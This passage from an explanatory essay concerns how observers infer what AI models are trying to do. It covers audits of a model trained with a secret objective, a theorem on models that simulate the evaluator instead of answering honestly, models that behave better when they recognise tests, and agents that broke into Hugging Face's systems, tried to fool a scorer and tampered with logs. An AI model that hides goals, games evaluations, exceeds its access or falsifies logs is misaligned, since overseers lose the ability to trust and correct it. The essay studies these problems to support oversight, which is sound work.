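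Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the responses, and it did not find the objective.

The successful teams did use the model's behaviour as evidence. For example, training had taught the model to keep its objective secret when it wrote as the assistant, but it could reveal the objective when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. The teams also used evidence from outside the model's behaviour. They searched the training data and found the documents about the biases, and some used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

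Only the fourth team had restricted access, so its failure could reflect its skill or luck rather than its access. It lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure also doesn't show which of them mattered more. The planted objective was probably easier to find in at least one way than an objective that emerged by accident, because the training data described it in plain language. An accidental objective might have no such documents.

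### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would say

An observer could also ask the model what it is trying to do. That works only if the model answers honestly, and honest answering can be hard to tell apart from other rules. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that labels computer code as correct or incorrect, with an engineer who checks its answers. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would conclude. Both rules earn full reward if the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, but they give different answers when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

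The paper's main theorem makes four assumptions:

- The training reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
- Training is indifferent between agents that are optimal in every training situation, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

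Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly. The proof is that both rules are optimal in training, so training may return either. The simulator gives wrong answers wherever the evaluator would. This problem has the same structure as that of the game-playing agents that pursued the wrong goal, with "what the engineer would say" as the proxy.

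The result depends mostly on the fourth assumption. The theorem shows that perfect feedback alone can't guarantee honesty but, like the earlier theorem about proxy goals, it doesn't show that training will go wrong. If networks learn honest reporting more easily, most trained models could be honest.

A second theorem covers an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the engineer always approves code with a certain kind of timing error. A model that calls such code incorrect loses reward, so every agent that is optimal in training must repeat the engineer's mistake. This result is stronger because it establishes what *must* happen, but it also requires stronger assumptions. The model's answers must affect only its reward, and the best way to answer must depend on the situation. Random mistakes that the model can't predict need not have this effect.

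Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. They assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and they set aside questions that have no counterpart in the model's picture of the world. Relaxing this assumption would probably make the problem harder. The result doesn't apply to training that uses something other than behaviour, and they suggest feedback based on a model's internal workings as one direction for research.

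An observer who only wants to test a finished model can distinguish the two rules by hiding a subtle bug in some code and asking whether the code is correct. The observer knows about the bug but the engineer would miss it, so the two rules lead to different responses. But a model that suspects the bug was planted may reason that whoever is asking already knows about it, and then both rules lead to the same answer again.

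### Models that recognise tests

Moving the cheese worked because the mouse did not know that anyone had moved it for a reason. Experiments that compare environments work only if the agent's goal stays the same, but a language model could follow the rule "obey the instructions if this looks like a test, and otherwise do whatever gets the highest score". It would behave just like a model that always obeys in every scenario it recognises as a test, so more tests of that kind would not distinguish the two.

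The strength of the evidence from passed tests depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose an observer is comparing an obedient model with one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises half of all tests, it has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten in a row, so ten passes are strong evidence for the obedient model. If it recognises 90% of them, it passes all ten 35% of the time, and ten passes raise the odds in favour of the obedient model by a factor of less than three. If it recognises all of them, passing is no evidence for either model. These figures assume that each recognition is independent, but tests by the same experimenter tend to share giveaways.

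One way to measure whether models can recognise tests is to ask them. In 2025, Joe Needham and co-authors showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real transcript 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model might never consider the question unprompted.

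Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, covers that case. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety test, the model wrote, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since a model needn't mention everything that influences it. When the researchers suppressed internal activity related to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, which is better evidence than the percentage because it shows that recognition can change behaviour.

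Test recognition can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that special training had reduced covert rule-breaking by the model o3 in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned being in a test. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests and behaving better in them, but we can't tell how much from the test results alone. All these figures describe models from 2025, so they don't show how often newer models recognise a test.

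### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to the tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, judged instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked.

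Either motive could have led to the break-in, but the order of events helps to tell them apart. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on all the tasks. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Agents that only lacked the solutions would have had little reason to go on like this once they could cheat on every task, but they would have had good reason to study the scorer if they didn't know whether it would accept the cheat.

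The investigators also had the agents' written messages, a kind of evidence that an observer of a mouse never gets. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. An agent can state its purpose outright in a message, but the message isn't independent of the behaviour it explains, because the agent may write what it expects its readers to accept. noze adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The timing of the agents' actions is harder to fake than their stated reasons, although attempts to tamper with logs make the timing less reliable too.

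The judgement is provisional for other reasons too. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI on the investigation, and OpenAI could redact their report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and they may not all have had the same motive.

Even if METR is right, understanding the scorer was probably a means to something else. The agents may have wanted a high score, or they may have treated whatever the scorer accepted as the definition of the task. Either motive would lead them to study the scorer, but the two could lead to different behaviour in work that nobody scores.

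An experimenter could test METR's explanation in a closed copy of the environment by giving the agents the scorer's code at the start, much as the experimenters let mice drink their fill before a test. If the agents attacked to learn how the scorer worked, they should no longer attack, but if they wanted the solutions, they should still try to get them.
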